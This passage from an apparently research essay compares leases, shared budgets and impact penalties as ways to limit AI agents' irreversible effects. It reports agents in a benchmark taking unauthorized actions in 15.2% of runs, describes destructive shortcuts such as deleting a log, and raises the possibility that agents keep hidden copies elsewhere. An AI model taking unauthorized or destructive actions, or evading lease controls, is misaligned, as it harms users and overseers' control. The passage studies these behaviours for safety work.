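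Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of total exposure. A price alert prompted all the agents to try to buy at once. When each agent had only its own limit, exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that amount on average. With a shared budget, exposure never exceeded the tolerance, but only 14% of the orders in the rush went through.

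Stopping the agents once losses reached the limit was much less effective, because the orders had already gone out by then. When reports of losses arrived 50 steps late, losses under this method ended at 2.2 times the limit.

The combined design is weakest in how it prices actions. If someone puts an action in the wrong category, or many agents lose money for the same reason at the same time, real losses can exceed the budget even though the accounts balance. The design therefore still needs a good measure of harm, as an impact penalty does, but only for the few actions that a lease can't cover.

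Suppose the web shop's owner allows $50 of irreversible loss per task. Deleting the log might cost $40, while moving it to other storage on a 90-day lease might cost $1. If the agent can see the prices and has a reason to save its budget, it will move the log, and the broker can then treat the log like anything else on a lease. Sending the email might cost $15, so an agent that had already deleted the log would need the owner's approval to send it.

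Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budgets refill after a set period. Unlike leased things, which disappear, permanent effects add up from one period to the next. Even $50 a week comes to $2,600 a year, so the owner should also keep a running total that never resets.

### An experiment to compare them

No published experiment appears to compare leases with an impact penalty on the same tasks. Parkinson and colleagues' plan for testing their own proposal is a good starting point for one. They would compare agents given no information about permission prices, agents told to prefer weaker permissions, agents shown the prices, and agents shown the prices and held to a budget. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of information from the effect of enforcement.

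An experiment on leases and penalties could also have four groups: neither, leases alone, a penalty alone, and both. Each task would need something that an agent might forget to remove and a destructive shortcut. Overman and Bayati's overseers could supply the penalty. After each run, the researchers would move the clock forward a week so that the leases had time to expire, then take an inventory.

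A comparison of leases and impact penalties would measure completed tasks, the cost of leftovers and permanent damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a way to measure part of the damage. It has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and a program checks the record of each run for actions the user didn't authorize. Eleven models took such an action in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. At that rate, about 270 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change if the rate fell by half. The rate differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of their tasks, so all the groups would need the same models.

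Leases should reduce the leftovers without affecting the deletions, while an impact penalty should reduce the deletions with little effect on the leftovers. Testing whether agents behave differently when they know about their leases would be more useful than confirming this. If they become more careless or start saving copies elsewhere, the drawbacks of leases would go beyond renewals and lost machines.
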